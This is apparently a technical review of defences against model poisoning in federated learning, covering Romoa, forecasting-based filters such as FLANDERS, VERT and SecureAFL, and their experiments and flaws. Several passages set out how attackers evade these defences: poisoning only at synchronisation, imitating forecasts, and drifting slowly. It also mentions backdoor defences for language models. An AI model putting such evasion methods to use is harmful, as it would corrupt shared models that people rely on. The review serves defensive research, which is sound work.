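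Like the Lookahead optimizer, Romoa explores for several steps and then makes a partial move, but in Romoa many clients explore at once and the server inspects their exploration for signs of poisoning. In both methods, "ahead" means before the next committed update, which is the slow-weight move in Lookahead and the aggregation in Romoa. Romoa's server scores local steps that have already happened. The provisional aggregate shows roughly where a plain average would put the model if the server stopped then. Romoa does not forecast what a client will send in the next round or estimate how later training will respond to an update.

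*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) uses "lookahead" in a stronger sense. Its Lookahead Defense fine-tunes a model that may already contain hidden poison, previewing candidate updates with a small buffer built from harmful inputs.

### The experiments of 2021

Mao and colleagues tested Romoa on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 10 to 200 clients whose data came from the same distribution. They compared it with Krum and with RFA, the geometric median rule. For the untargeted attack, they used a method by Fang, Cao, Jia and Gong (2020), which searches for an update that pushes the global model in the opposite direction from normal. The targeted attack made the model mistake one class for another, such as a 6 for a 3.

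In the table below, the error under the untargeted attack is one minus the accuracy, so random guessing among the ten classes gives an error of about 0.90. Under the targeted attack, the error is the model's confidence in the label the attacker wants.

| Task and attack | Clients (malicious) | No defence | Krum | RFA | Romoa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 10 (3) | 0.886 | 0.171 | 0.106 | 0.044 |
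| MNIST, untargeted | 10 (4) | 0.886 | 0.898 | 0.884 | 0.043 |
| MNIST, untargeted | 100 (33) | 0.886 | 0.884 | 0.886 | 0.189 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 10 (3) | 0.900 | 0.916 | 0.900 | 0.474 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 200 (1) | 0.899 | 0.906 | 0.861 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 200 (99) | 0.900 | 0.913 | 0.900 | 0.889 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 10 (4) | 0.969 | 0.100 | 0.714 | 0.129 |

Romoa's most striking result is on MNIST with four attackers among ten clients, where it kept the error at 0.043 while both other defences failed completely. However, Krum's proof covers at most three attackers among ten clients, and the largest number of attackers Mao and colleagues tested at each other scale (9 of 20, 49 of 100 and 99 of 200) also exceeded the proof's limit by one. The comparison with three attackers is fairer to Krum, and Romoa's error was still about a quarter of Krum's.

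On CIFAR-10 with 200 clients, Romoa barely improved on having no defence against the untargeted attack, with an error between 0.875 and 0.889 depending on the number of attackers. The attack is probably not the only cause of this high error. With a single attacker, Romoa's error rose from 0.391 among 10 clients to 0.740 among 100 and 0.875 among 200, even though the attacker's share of the clients became much smaller. Without results for 200 clients and no attack, it is impossible to tell how much of the error comes from poor training in general.

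Krum did better than Romoa against the targeted attack on CIFAR-10 in every test with 10 or 20 clients. With 10 clients, Krum's error was between 0.100 and 0.103, compared with 0.107 to 0.129 for Romoa. RFA also did slightly better than Romoa in several tests with one attacker.

Some of the published figures look unreliable because several six-digit values repeat across conditions that should have been separate runs. For example, with 99 attackers among 200 clients, Romoa's targeted error is 0.211517 on both datasets. Copying errors are the most likely explanation. The table above contains none of the repeated values, except those at the guessing rate.

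The experiments also can't show that Romoa worked because it watched local steps, since it differs from Krum and RFA in several ways at once. It combines three similarity scores, carries weights over from earlier steps, weights parameters separately and synchronises clients only partially. Mao and colleagues did not run an ablation, a test that removes one component at a time. The obvious ablation would apply the same scores and weights to the final uploads alone.

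The Romoa paper reports one test with heterogeneous data, in which each of ten clients had a single class and one client was malicious. The test did not include Krum or RFA.

| | No attack | Targeted attack | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no defence | 0.149 | 0.881 | 0.895 |
| MNIST, Romoa | 0.134 | 0.433 | 0.163 |
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 0.461 | 0.972 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10, Romoa | 0.424 | 0.738 | 0.571 |

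Romoa held up well against the untargeted attack on MNIST. If the attacker's class was missing from all honest clients' data, even a perfect defence that ignored the attacker would have an error of about 0.10. The targeted attack was far more successful than with identically distributed data, where Romoa kept the attacker's confidence to 0.008 on MNIST and 0.107 on CIFAR-10. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that such failures generally occur because backdoor defences usually assume that honest clients sit close together and malicious ones lie outside the group, which holds only when clients' data are identically distributed.

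The test also provides little evidence about honest outliers, because every client holds a different class and so all of them are equally unusual. The 2021 experiments do not include the harder case for a similarity score, in which one honest client has rare data and the other nine resemble each other.

### The game-theoretic theorem

Mao and colleagues also state a theorem that federated learning with Romoa is secure against model poisoning if fewer than half the clients are adversarial. Their argument treats training as a repeated game between rational clients. In each round, client $i$ chooses a dose of poison $x_i$, from 0 (honest) to 1 (full poisoning). Without a defence, its payoff is

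$$u_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(1-x_j) + x_i$$

The first term is the benefit of learning with the others, and the second is the reward for attacking. If one of ten clients attacks fully and the others don't attack, the attacker gets 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 while the others get 0.9 each, so every client prefers to attack.

To represent Romoa, they multiply each client's contribution by a price $e_j$:

$$u_i^* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j\,(1-x_j) + x_i, \qquad e_j = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_i \le x_j\\ 1-x_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

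A client that poisons more than client $j$ therefore learns less from $j$. Mao and colleagues conclude that this game has only one Nash equilibrium, in which all clients are honest. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

The printed payoffs do not support this conclusion. Suppose client $i$ chooses a dose $x$ above zero and all the other clients are honest. The $n-1$ honest clients and client $i$ itself each contribute $(1-x)/n$ to client $i$'s payoff, so the total is $(1-x) + x = 1$, whatever the dose. Its payoff is also 1 if it is honest, so it loses nothing by attacking.

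If every client poisons fully, nobody learns anything and each client earns its attack reward of 1. A client that lowers its dose to $x$ would earn $(1-x)/n + x$, which is less than 1. Universal poisoning is therefore also an equilibrium, and a firmer one than universal honesty, because any client that deviates from it earns less.

Any dose that all clients share is an equilibrium. When everyone chooses the same $x$, each client's payoff is $(1-x)+x=1$, the maximum possible in this game because no term in the sum can exceed $(1-x_i)/n$. A client that poisons fully gets 1 whatever the others do, but an honest client gets less than 1 as soon as anyone else poisons. With ten clients and one full attacker, an honest client gets 0.9 and could raise that to 1 by also poisoning fully.

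Raising the penalty would not solve the problem, because it only reduces what an attacker learns, not its reward for attacking. The actual defence works mainly by reducing the attacker's influence, which should reduce that reward. Multiplying the reward in the payoffs by a factor $c$ below 1 would make honesty strictly best when all others are honest, but universal poisoning would still be an equilibrium for any $c$ above $1/n$.

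Repeating the game does not establish the theorem either. Mao and colleagues rely on the result that a finitely repeated game repeats the equilibrium of a single round, but this holds for certain only if the single-round equilibrium is unique. The payoffs do not depend on the condition that fewer than half the clients are adversarial. They are also not derived from the weights that Romoa computes, so even a correct proof would show only that a certain kind of rational client prefers honesty. It would not show that Romoa limits the damage from a client that attacks anyway.

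### The 2024 version

*Secure Model Aggregation Against Poisoning Attacks for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor called Romoa-AFL. The paper repeats the payoffs and the claim of uniqueness and extends the theorem to the new method, so the case for both methods rests on the experiments.

AFL stands for agnostic federated learning, an earlier framework in which the server does not know what mixture of the clients' data the model will face, and trains it for the worst one. Mao and colleagues changed their method because similarity scores raise many false alarms when data are heterogeneous. For each layer of the network, Romoa-AFL now works as follows:

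1. The server sorts the clients' updates into clusters by Euclidean distance and computes the centre of each cluster.
2. It gives a client more weight the closer its update lies to the centres of neighbouring clusters, and averages these weights within each cluster.
3. It smooths the cluster weights over time, as Romoa does.
4. It clips the cluster centres to a range set by the medians of the clusters' largest and smallest values, and aggregates the clipped centres in place of the clients' own updates.

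A group of colluding attackers with similar updates thus counts as one centre in the aggregate. The clipping also limits extreme values, which the original method did not.

The number of clusters falls during training according to

$$C_t = \max\left(2,\; \left\lceil \frac{C_0}{1+\gamma(t-1)} \right\rceil\right)$$

where $C_0$ is half the number of clients by default. If $\gamma$ here is the moving rate, which the experiments set to 0.9, ten clients reach two clusters at the third step and 100 clients at the 28th. With only two clusters, the server can no longer compare a client with several neighbouring centres, and Mao and colleagues have it weight clusters by size. For most of a long training run, then, Romoa-AFL would mainly be judging updates by which group is larger, much like a single-round rule.

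The printed formulas do not quite achieve even that, because the last one divides each cluster's contribution by the number of its members. With one cluster of nine clients and another of one, and ignoring the smoothing over time, the lone client's centre would get about four times the weight of the larger cluster's centre. Mao and colleagues intend the opposite, so the formula probably contains a mistake or their program differs from it.

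It is also unclear how much lookahead remains. The printed algorithm lists $\tau$ as an input but never uses it. In it, clients send an update and download the new global model after every step, so there is no local path to observe between synchronisations. Yet the experiments list $\tau = 4$, and the discussion of attacks assumes that lookahead and synchronisation are separate steps.

The experiments used MNIST and SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs, with 10 to 200 clients and mostly heterogeneous data. Mao and colleagues compared the method with ten other defences. Several, including DnC, which removes updates with high outlier scores, did well when attackers were few but declined sharply as they approached half the clients. Romoa-AFL declined much less. In some tests its accuracy was comparable to that of FLTrust and SageFlow, which had 200 clean images on the server.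 Against fake clients added by the attacker, its accuracy stayed above 77% even at the largest number of attackers.

In the worst untargeted case, Mao and colleagues report about 76% accuracy for Romoa-AFL and 70% for the original Romoa. The 70% excludes Romoa's results on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy had fallen to about 11%, and the 2024 experiments do not use that dataset. The original Romoa did better in some targeted tests.

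The most informative 2024 experiment tests an attack designed to evade the defence. The attacker behaves honestly during the lookahead steps, earns a high weight, and sends its poisoned model only at synchronisation. In the four-step example, C could copy A's first three uploads and then send (−1, −2). With 40 attackers among 100 clients on moderately heterogeneous MNIST data, the attack's success rate was about 0.26 when the attackers knew the aggregation rule and its timing but not the honest clients' gradients. It rose to about 0.78 when they also knew those gradients and could imitate honest models closely.

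Mao and colleagues explain that the server relies on past trust scores, so it cannot react to poison that arrives at the last moment. Observing more steps therefore gives an attacker who waits until then more opportunities to look honest. They consider this attack unrealistic unless the server colludes with the attacker. But with a fixed interval of four steps, an attacker could identify the last step by counting its own uploads.

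Mao and colleagues suggest two remedies. The server could randomly vary the number of lookahead steps, so that attackers do not know which upload will count. This seems promising because the server could decide after receiving the uploads, but they give no results for it. The server could also synchronise more often, so that each poisoned aggregate does less damage before the next one. But if it synchronised after every step, there would be no local path left to observe.

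No independent test of Romoa or Romoa-AFL seems to have appeared, and the two papers share three of their four authors. Independent tests matter in this field. *BackFed* (2025) ran many backdoor attacks and defences in one benchmark, and several popular ones performed worse than earlier publications had reported. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) identifies the experimental setup as something researchers on poisoning defences often overlook.

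### Communication and privacy

Romoa needs $\tau$ uploads per client for each aggregation instead of one. For a model with ten million parameters at four bytes each, an upload is 40 megabytes. With $\tau = 4$, a client sends 160 megabytes per round, and 100 clients together send 16 gigabytes instead of 4.

Romoa compares even less well with ordinary federated averaging, where a round usually contains many more local steps. Under Romoa, the 300 steps that produce a single update in the earlier example would require 300 uploads and 75 synchronisations. A few hospitals with fast connections might accept this, and the 2024 paper is explicitly about cross-silo learning. For phones, the extra communication would undo the main saving of federated averaging.

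Observing every local step also exposes more about the clients' data. In Romoa all clients use the same learning rate $\eta$, and a local step changes the model by $-\eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient on one batch. A server that knows $\eta$ can subtract one upload from the next and divide by $-\eta$ to recover the exact gradient of a single batch of, say, 64 examples, whereas an ordinary update would show only the combined effect of all the steps. With the earlier language model, whose gradient reveals which words a user typed, the server would learn the words in each batch separately. *Toward privacy-preserving, secure, and fair federated learning*, a dissertation, warns that intermediate model parameters can leak sensitive information even when the datasets stay private.

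In 2021, Mao and colleagues assumed that clients can trust the server, and justified this by citing secure aggregation protocols, which protect clients from an untrustworthy server. But these protocols hide the individual uploads that Romoa has to compare. In 2024, Mao and colleagues acknowledged that Romoa-AFL offers no guarantee against attacks that infer private training data.

Other researchers have tried to combine poisoning detection with privacy. *PDSA-FL* (2025) groups clients by similarity without revealing their model parameters, and *SRFed* (2026) uses functional encryption, which lets the server compute chosen functions of encrypted data without decrypting it. A version of Romoa built on such methods would have to protect every local step as well as the final update, which would multiply the cryptographic overhead by roughly $\tau$.

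## Forecasting what a client should send next

A server that keeps a record of each client can use it to predict the client's next update. When the update arrives, the server compares it with the prediction and treats a large error as a sign of poisoning.

Comparing a client's update with a forecast shows how far the client has moved from its own past behaviour, which a single-round comparison can't show. An honest client with steady data can pass this test, however unusual the data are. The test also seems to work without an honest majority, because it doesn't depend on what most clients send.

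### Predicting from the last update

The earliest defence of this kind was FLDetector (Zhang, Cao, Jia and Gong, 2022), according to Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *How to Defend Against Large-scale Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*. Its forecast starts from the client's last gradient and corrects for how far the global model has moved since:

$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

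Here $g_i^{t-1}$ is client $i$'s previous gradient, $w_t$ is the global model, and $H_t$ estimates the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the model's parameters change. If the loss is quadratic, the Hessian is the same everywhere and the formula is exact apart from noise. For a model with $d$ parameters, the Hessian has $d^2$ entries, so the server never constructs the full matrix. It uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, to approximate the product on the right from a few recent changes in the model and the gradients.

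FLDetector uses one Hessian estimate for all clients. The server averages each client's normalised errors over several rounds, groups the clients by this average, and treats the group with the larger errors as malicious. This step does compare clients with each other, but by their errors rather than their updates.

### A forecast for three clients

Suppose the model has one parameter, which rises by 0.2 each round, from 1.0 in round 1 to 1.6 in round 4. An honest client's data call for a value of 3.0, and its update is half the remaining distance plus a little noise. Its updates therefore shrink by about 0.10 per round, and the server forecasts each client's last update minus 0.10. (The correction is negative because the server adds updates, whereas it subtracts gradients.)

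| Client | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Forecast error, rounds 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady honest client | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 |
| Intermittent attacker | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.80 | 0.70 | 0.00, 1.60, 1.60 |
| Steady attacker | −1.00 | −1.10 | −1.20 | −1.30 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

The intermittent attacker poisons only in round 3, and its error in that round rises far above the honest client's. The error is just as large in round 4, when the attacker behaves honestly again, because the server is forecasting from the poisoned update.

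The steady attacker looks less suspicious than the honest client. It trains normally towards a false target of −1.0, so its updates follow the same equation as honest ones, and it adds no noise. Comparing updates within the round would easily expose it if attackers were few. But an honest client whose data called for −1.0 would also pass the forecast, so the server needs other evidence to separate the two, such as the effect of their updates on the loss.

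### Learning the forecast from data

FLDetector derives its forecast from calculus. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, introduced FLANDERS, which fits a forecast to the clients' past models instead. The server writes the models it received in one round side by side as the columns of a matrix $\Theta_{t-1}$, and predicts the next matrix as

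$$\hat\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B$$

This is a matrix autoregressive model, which predicts a matrix from its previous value. $A$ lets the forecast for one parameter depend on the other parameters, and $B$ lets the forecast for one client depend on the other clients. The server fits $A$ and $B$ to recent rounds by alternately solving for each with the other fixed. Each client's score is the distance between its actual model and its column in the forecast. The server passes only the $k$ clients with the lowest scores to an aggregation rule.

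For a model with ten million parameters, $A$ would have $10^{14}$ entries. *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, the later version of the paper, therefore forecasts only 500 randomly chosen parameters in its experiments. With 100 clients, $A$ and $B$ together still have 260,000 entries, while the two past rounds used for fitting contain only 100,000 numbers. Many pairs of matrices fit the past equally well, so the forecast depends on which pair the algorithm finds.

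FLANDERS assumes that honest clients are more predictable than malicious ones. Gabrielli and colleagues tested this on MNIST by measuring how much information a client's model in one round gives about its model in the next. The honest client was more predictable under all four attacks they tried. The evidence was weakest for Baruch and colleagues' attack, in which malicious updates stay within the normal spread of honest ones.

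VERT, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses a small neural network as the predictor. Its input combines the client's last update $g_i^{t-1}$ with the last global update $g^{t-1}$:

$$\hat p_i^{\,t} = f_{\text{pred}}\big(f_{\text{proj}}(a \odot g_i^{\,t-1} + b \odot g^{\,t-1})\big)$$

The vectors $a$ and $b$ hold a learned weight for each parameter, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The projector $f_{\text{proj}}$ compresses the result to 128 or 256 numbers, which keeps the predictor $f_{\text{pred}}$ small. The server trains the predictor on the last ten rounds, compresses each client's actual update in the same way, and computes the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual updates. It keeps the $\kappa$ clients with the highest similarity.

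### Detection rates and false alarms

Gabrielli and colleagues compared FLANDERS with FLDetector in a system of 100 clients with heterogeneous data, all taking part in each of 50 rounds. The table shows their results converted to the share of attackers caught and the false exclusion rate, the share of honest updates that a defence excludes. The "search attack" is the one by Fang, Cao, Jia and Gong that Mao and colleagues used against Romoa.

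| Malicious clients | Attack and task | FLDetector: caught | FLDetector: false exclusion | FLANDERS: caught | FLANDERS: false exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Baruch and colleagues, MNIST | 22% | 19.5% | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | Search attack, MNIST | 20% | 20% | 13% | 22% |
| 20 | Search attack, CIFAR-10 | 22% | 19.5% | 58% | 10.5% |
| 80 | Search attack, MNIST | 80% | 80% | 100% | 0% |

FLDetector did no better than excluding 20 of the 100 clients at random, which would also catch about 20% of the attackers and exclude about 20% of the honest clients. FLANDERS was perfect in most tests, including every test with 80 attackers. Its main failure was against the search attack with 20 attackers on MNIST, where it caught fewer attackers than random exclusion would have. The global model reached 62% accuracy with the filter and 63% without it.

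The design of the test favoured FLANDERS in two ways. The attacker corrupted a new random set of clients every round, so with 20% of clients malicious, an attacking client had usually been honest the round before, like the intermittent attacker in the example. This also put FLDetector at a disadvantage, because it averages errors over several rounds on the assumption that the attackers stay the same. Gabrielli and colleagues themselves give this as one reason for its poor result.

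The other advantage is that both filters were apparently given the number of attackers. Precision (the share of excluded clients that were malicious) equals recall (the share of malicious clients excluded) in every result, which happens only if a filter excludes exactly as many clients as there are attackers. Yet a stated advantage of FLANDERS is that it works without this number. The match between precision and recall also suggests that the test of FLDetector left out its clustering step, which would not normally produce a group of exactly the right size. A real server would have to rely on a guess at this number. If it allowed for 20 attackers among 100 clients and there were none, it would exclude 20 honest clients every round.

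Wang and colleagues made a similar choice when they tested VERT with mostly malicious clients. With 80% of clients malicious, the server selected 80 clients per round, about 16 of them honest, and kept 15. With 90% malicious, it selected 90, about nine of them honest, and kept eight.

The accuracies reported for VERT are the highest the global model reached. With 80% of clients malicious and identically distributed data, VERT followed by Krum reached 62% on MNIST under the attack of Baruch and colleagues, while the rival defences stayed around 10%, the rate of random guessing. With heterogeneous data, the same combination reached only 11%. On CIFAR-10 it reached 16% to 17% with either kind of data. VERT did much better against random noise, reaching 75% on heterogeneous MNIST data when followed by plain averaging. The claim that VERT withstands a malicious majority therefore holds for some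 attacks but not others.

The forecasts separated honest and malicious clients less sharply than one might expect. Under the noise attack, cosine similarity was close to 1 for honest clients and 0.86 to 0.88 for malicious ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that similarity was high for malicious clients because the predictor learned the statistical pattern of the noise. Another possible cause is that the projector and the predictor both end in a softmax, which turns any vector into positive numbers that add up to one. The cosine between two such vectors cannot be negative, and it is close to 1 whenever both are nearly uniform.

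### Attackers that match the forecast

The steady attacker shows a general weakness of forecasting, which Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge. Two successive poisoned models from the same client are probably close together, so a forecast fitted to them would give the client a low score. FLANDERS therefore replaces each flagged model in its history with the client's previous model or the current global model. If the server in the example replaced the intermittent attacker's −0.80 with its previous 0.90, the forecast for round 4 would be 0.80 and the error only 0.10. The client could return as soon as it behaved honestly, but would still look suspicious if it kept poisoning.

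Forecasting works only if the server flags the first poisoned update. If a client sends poisoned updates from the start, the server has no honest updates from that client to compare them with. Gabrielli and colleagues recommend a robust rule such as Krum for the first round, but Krum requires most clients to be honest.

Another test used attackers that run the forecasting model themselves and send its predictions in place of trained parameters. Five of the 20 clients were malicious, and in the harder version they knew which parameters the server was forecasting.

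| Aggregation, with attackers that know the forecast parameters | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 78% | 25% |
| FLANDERS, then plain average | 65% | 10% |
| Multi-Krum | 86% | 23% |
| FLANDERS, then Multi-Krum | 73% | 10% |

When the attackers knew which parameters the server used, FLANDERS made the damage worse. Their malicious updates matched the forecast better than honest ones did, so the filter was more likely to keep them. When the attackers had to guess the parameters and chose the last layer, the filter reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points with plain averaging and improved Multi-Krum's results on two of three tasks. Gabrielli and colleagues consider the first case unrealistic, and a server can keep its choice of parameters secret. But the steady attacker in the three-client example didn't need to know the forecast.

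The same weakness limits any claim that these defences can withstand a malicious majority. Suppose 80 of 100 clients train normally towards the same false target from the first round. Their updates are then as predictable as the honest ones, so a forecast cannot pick out the honest minority. The experiments did not test this case. In the VERT experiments, the attack began in round 3, after two honest rounds. According to the FLANDERS set-up description, the attack starts in round 1, but in the published accuracy curves for 80% malicious clients it starts in round 3, which would leave the two-round history clean. FLDetector needs a longer clean start. Wang and colleagues note that its original tests allowed 50 rounds for estimating the Hessian, and they blame the early attack for FLDetector's failure in their own tests.

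### Forecasts in the defences of 2026

Two defences from 2026 use a forecast as one part of a larger system. Tabassum and Wu (2026), in *STAR-FL*, aim to stop backdoors. Their server keeps an exponential moving average of each client's updates and measures its cosine similarity with the current update $\Delta_i^t$:

$$R_i^t = \beta R_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\Delta_i^t, \qquad \gamma_i^t = \cos(R_i^t, \Delta_i^t)$$

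It then groups clients by $\gamma_i^t$ and flags the smaller group. In the printed formula, $R_i^t$ already contains the update it is supposed to predict, so it is not quite a forecast. Suppose a client's past average is (1, 0), $\beta$ is 0.5, and the client now sends (0, 1), at a right angle to that average. A true forecast would give a similarity of 0, but the formula gives 0.71. If the client sends (0, 10) instead, the similarity rises to 0.995, so an attacker can look more consistent by making its update larger. A new client's average starts at zero, so its first update always gets a similarity of 1.

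STAR-FL also compares clients within the round. It divides their last-layer updates into two clusters and treats the cluster whose members are more alike as suspicious, on the assumption that attackers share a goal. After filtering, it reverses the update to any parameter for which the remaining clients do not clearly agree on a direction. Tabassum and Wu write that the server excludes a client only if both tests flag it, but their algorithm excludes a client if either test does. The difference matters to honest clients because the comparison within the round marks one of the two clusters as suspicious even when nobody is attacking.

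The main tests used 20 clients, half of which took part in each round, and attackers who poisoned every third round. With STAR-FL and 30% of clients malicious, the backdoor worked on 3.6% of the chosen images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 4.1% of those from CIFAR-10, compared with 100% and 77.5% under plain averaging. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.6 and 6.1 percentage points compared with training without an attack. STAR-FL did less well on heterogeneous data. On the most uneven split, with 30% of clients malicious, the backdoor worked on 20% of the Fashion-MNIST images and 13% of those from CIFAR-10.

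These figures do not show how much the forecast contributed. Tabassum and Wu tested the parts separately with 10% of clients malicious:

| Parts in use | Backdoor success, Fashion-MNIST | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| Comparison within the round only | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversal step only | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| Forecast and reversal step | 2.7% | 6.1% |
| All three | 2.3% | 3.2% |

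Adding the forecast to the reversal step made the backdoor slightly more successful on both tasks. All three parts together gave the best result on CIFAR-10, but not on Fashion-MNIST. Each task has 1,000 test images in the attacked class, so most of these differences amount to 10 to 20 images and may be due to chance.

*SecureAFL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasts mainly to fill in missing updates. In asynchronous federated learning, the server changes the global model as soon as any client responds, so slow clients do not hold up the others. The server therefore has only one new update at a time and no others to compare it with. SecureAFL estimates what every other client would have sent, using a formula like FLDetector's but with a separate Hessian estimate for each client. It then takes the coordinate-wise median of the new update and the estimates.

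Before that, a filter checks whether the client's update has changed too abruptly. Let $g_i$ be the new update, computed from the global model $w$, and let $g_i'$ be the client's previous update, computed from $w'$. The server calculates

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\|g_i - g_i'\|}{\|w - w'\|}$$

and rejects the update if $\lambda_i$ is above the 80th percentile of all the values recorded so far. In the three-client example, this ratio is 0.4 to 0.65 for the honest client, 8.5 for the intermittent attacker in round 3, and 0.5 for the steady attacker throughout. Gao and colleagues accept that the estimates for malicious clients remain adversarial, which is why they use a median and assume an honest majority.

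Because the filter uses a percentile threshold, it rejects about a fifth of all updates even when every client is honest, provided the ratios keep the same distribution over time. This has little effect on the global model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, its error is 23%, compared with 22% for ordinary asynchronous training. But this average does not show whether the filter keeps rejecting the same clients.

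With 20% of the 50 clients malicious, SecureAFL kept the CIFAR-10 error between 29% and 35% under five untargeted attacks, and five backdoor attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time. With ordinary asynchronous training, the error was between 37% and 86%, and the backdoors succeeded at least 88% of the time. Zeno++, another defence, which keeps 100 clean examples on the server, had a lower error than SecureAFL under the adaptive attack, 32% compared with 35%.

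None of the experiments on FLANDERS, VERT, STAR-FL or SecureAFL includes client momentum, so they don't show whether forecasting uses a client's history better than a running average does.

### Clients that take part rarely

A forecast is useful only if the server sees the same client often enough. Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, put this in a theorem about defences that test each client's history. If a client joins each round with probability $q$, the number of times $K$ that the server sees it in $T$ rounds follows a binomial distribution. To detect a constant bias $b$ against noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the server needs

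$$K \ge \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\|b\|^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate the server accepts, $\beta$ is the chance it accepts of missing the attacker, and the $z$ values are the matching points of the normal distribution. With 5% false alarms and a 20% chance of missing the attacker, a bias of one standard deviation takes eight observations. A bias of 0.3 standard deviations takes 88, or about 880 rounds if the client joins one round in ten. If a test needs ten observations and the window is 50 rounds, such a client has a 97.5% chance of providing too few.

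The theorem covers small constant biases. A sudden large jump can stand out after two observations, but FLANDERS needs them to fall in consecutive rounds. If every client joins each round with 10% probability, the server has a forecast for only about one in ten of the clients it selects. It scores the rest by their distance from the current global model, which is the length of their update. An honest client with unusual data often sends a long update, so the method can penalise honest outliers, which forecasting was meant to avoid. Gabrielli and colleagues recognise that FLANDERS becomes a heuristic similar to Krum when there are very many clients, and they recommend it for cross-silo learning.

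VERT has a similar fallback. It replaces a missing client's update with the last global update, so it judges a returning client by how closely that client resembles the group. SecureAFL can forecast across longer gaps, but with 50 clients responding in random order, the average gap is 50 rounds, and the model may change a lot in that time. SecureAFL's bound on the training error includes a constant term for bad estimates, which more training doesn't remove.

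An attacker can also create gaps deliberately by returning under new identities. FLANDERS and VERT would then use their fallbacks, while STAR-FL's forecast would accept each new identity's first update.

Behfar and Mortier propose a different defence for clients that appear rarely. The server trains several copies of the model on different random groups of clients and checks whether the copies drift apart. If a fraction $p$ of clients adds a bias $b$, the expected squared distance between two copies grows by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)\|b\|^2$. They report that the method detected poisoning earlier and more reliably than FLANDERS in simulations with a small language model. The training text consisted of short handwritten prompts, with fixed trigger phrases for the malicious clients, so the advantage may not carry over to realistic text. The expected distance would also grow by the same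 amount if the clients adding the bias were honest but had different data.

### Slow drift and sudden changes

An attacker can move away from honest behaviour gradually. Suppose a client in the earlier example starts with the honest target of 3.0 and lowers it by 0.04 every round. This adds only 0.02 to its forecast error, no more than the honest client's noise. After 100 rounds its target is −1.0, the same as the steady attacker's. The errors always have the same sign, so a server that added them up would eventually detect the drift, but a score based on the size of each error discards the sign.

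Sudden changes cause the opposite problem, because honest clients can change abruptly too. A hospital may replace its scanners, for example, or a phone's user may switch languages. Suppose an honest client's data call for 3.0 in the first two rounds and for 1.0 from round 3. Its updates are 1.00, 0.90, −0.20 and −0.30. The forecast for round 3 is 0.80, so the error is 1.00 and the server will probably exclude the client. What happens next depends on how the server treats the rejected update:

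- If the server keeps −0.20 in its history, the forecast for round 4 is −0.30, which is exactly right. The client can return after one round, but so could an attacker that switched to a false target and stayed there.
- If the server puts the old update of 0.90 back into its history, as FLANDERS may do, the forecast for round 4 is 0.80 and the error rises to 1.10. The server keeps a persistent attacker out, but it also keeps out the honest client for as long as its new data last.

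SecureAFL's algorithm, as printed, uses the last update a client sent for its comparisons and forecasts, even if the server rejected that update. A poisoned update can therefore affect the median one round later, through an estimate based on it. STAR-FL also keeps updating its average for flagged clients. If $\beta$ is 0.9, a client that changes direction needs about seven rounds before its new updates outweigh its old ones. VERT replaces a rejected update with the global one, so a client whose data have changed must resemble the group before the server accepts its updates again. FLDetector averages a client's errors over a window of rounds. With a ten-round window, a single error of 1.00 would raise the client's score by 0.10 until it left the window.

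The experiments on FLANDERS, VERT, STAR-FL and SecureAFL gave each client a fixed dataset, so they do not measure how often these defences exclude honest clients whose data change.

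## Estimating what an update will do to later training

A server can estimate whether an update is harmful by comparing how the global model would develop with the update and without it. This is lookahead in the strict sense. It is a more direct test than forecast error, which alone does not show whether an update is harmful.

For client $i$'s update in round $t$, the harm over the next $H$ rounds is

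$$D_i(H) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,h-1}\left[L(w_{t+h}) - L(w_{t+h}^{-i})\right]$$

Here $L$ is the loss the server chooses to measure, $w_{t+h}$ is the global model $h$ rounds later if the server includes the update, and $w_{t+h}^{-i}$ is the model if it does not. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives distant rounds less weight. With $H=1$, the server only has to evaluate the model right after aggregation, but with a larger $H$ it also has to predict how the update will affect later training.

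### Damage that fades and damage that lasts

Honest training repairs some damage quickly and some very slowly. Suppose a model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and the honest clients' loss is $\tfrac12(x^2 + 0.01y^2)$, which has a curvature of 1 in the $x$ direction and 0.01 in the $y$ direction. In each round the honest clients take one gradient step of size 0.5, which multiplies $x$ by 0.5 and $y$ by 0.995. The model is at the minimum, (0, 0), when a poisoned update moves it by 1 along either $x$ or $y$.

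| | Steep direction | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance after 20 rounds | 0.000001 | 0.905 |
| Rise in loss at once | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Rise in loss after 20 rounds | practically 0 | 0.004 |
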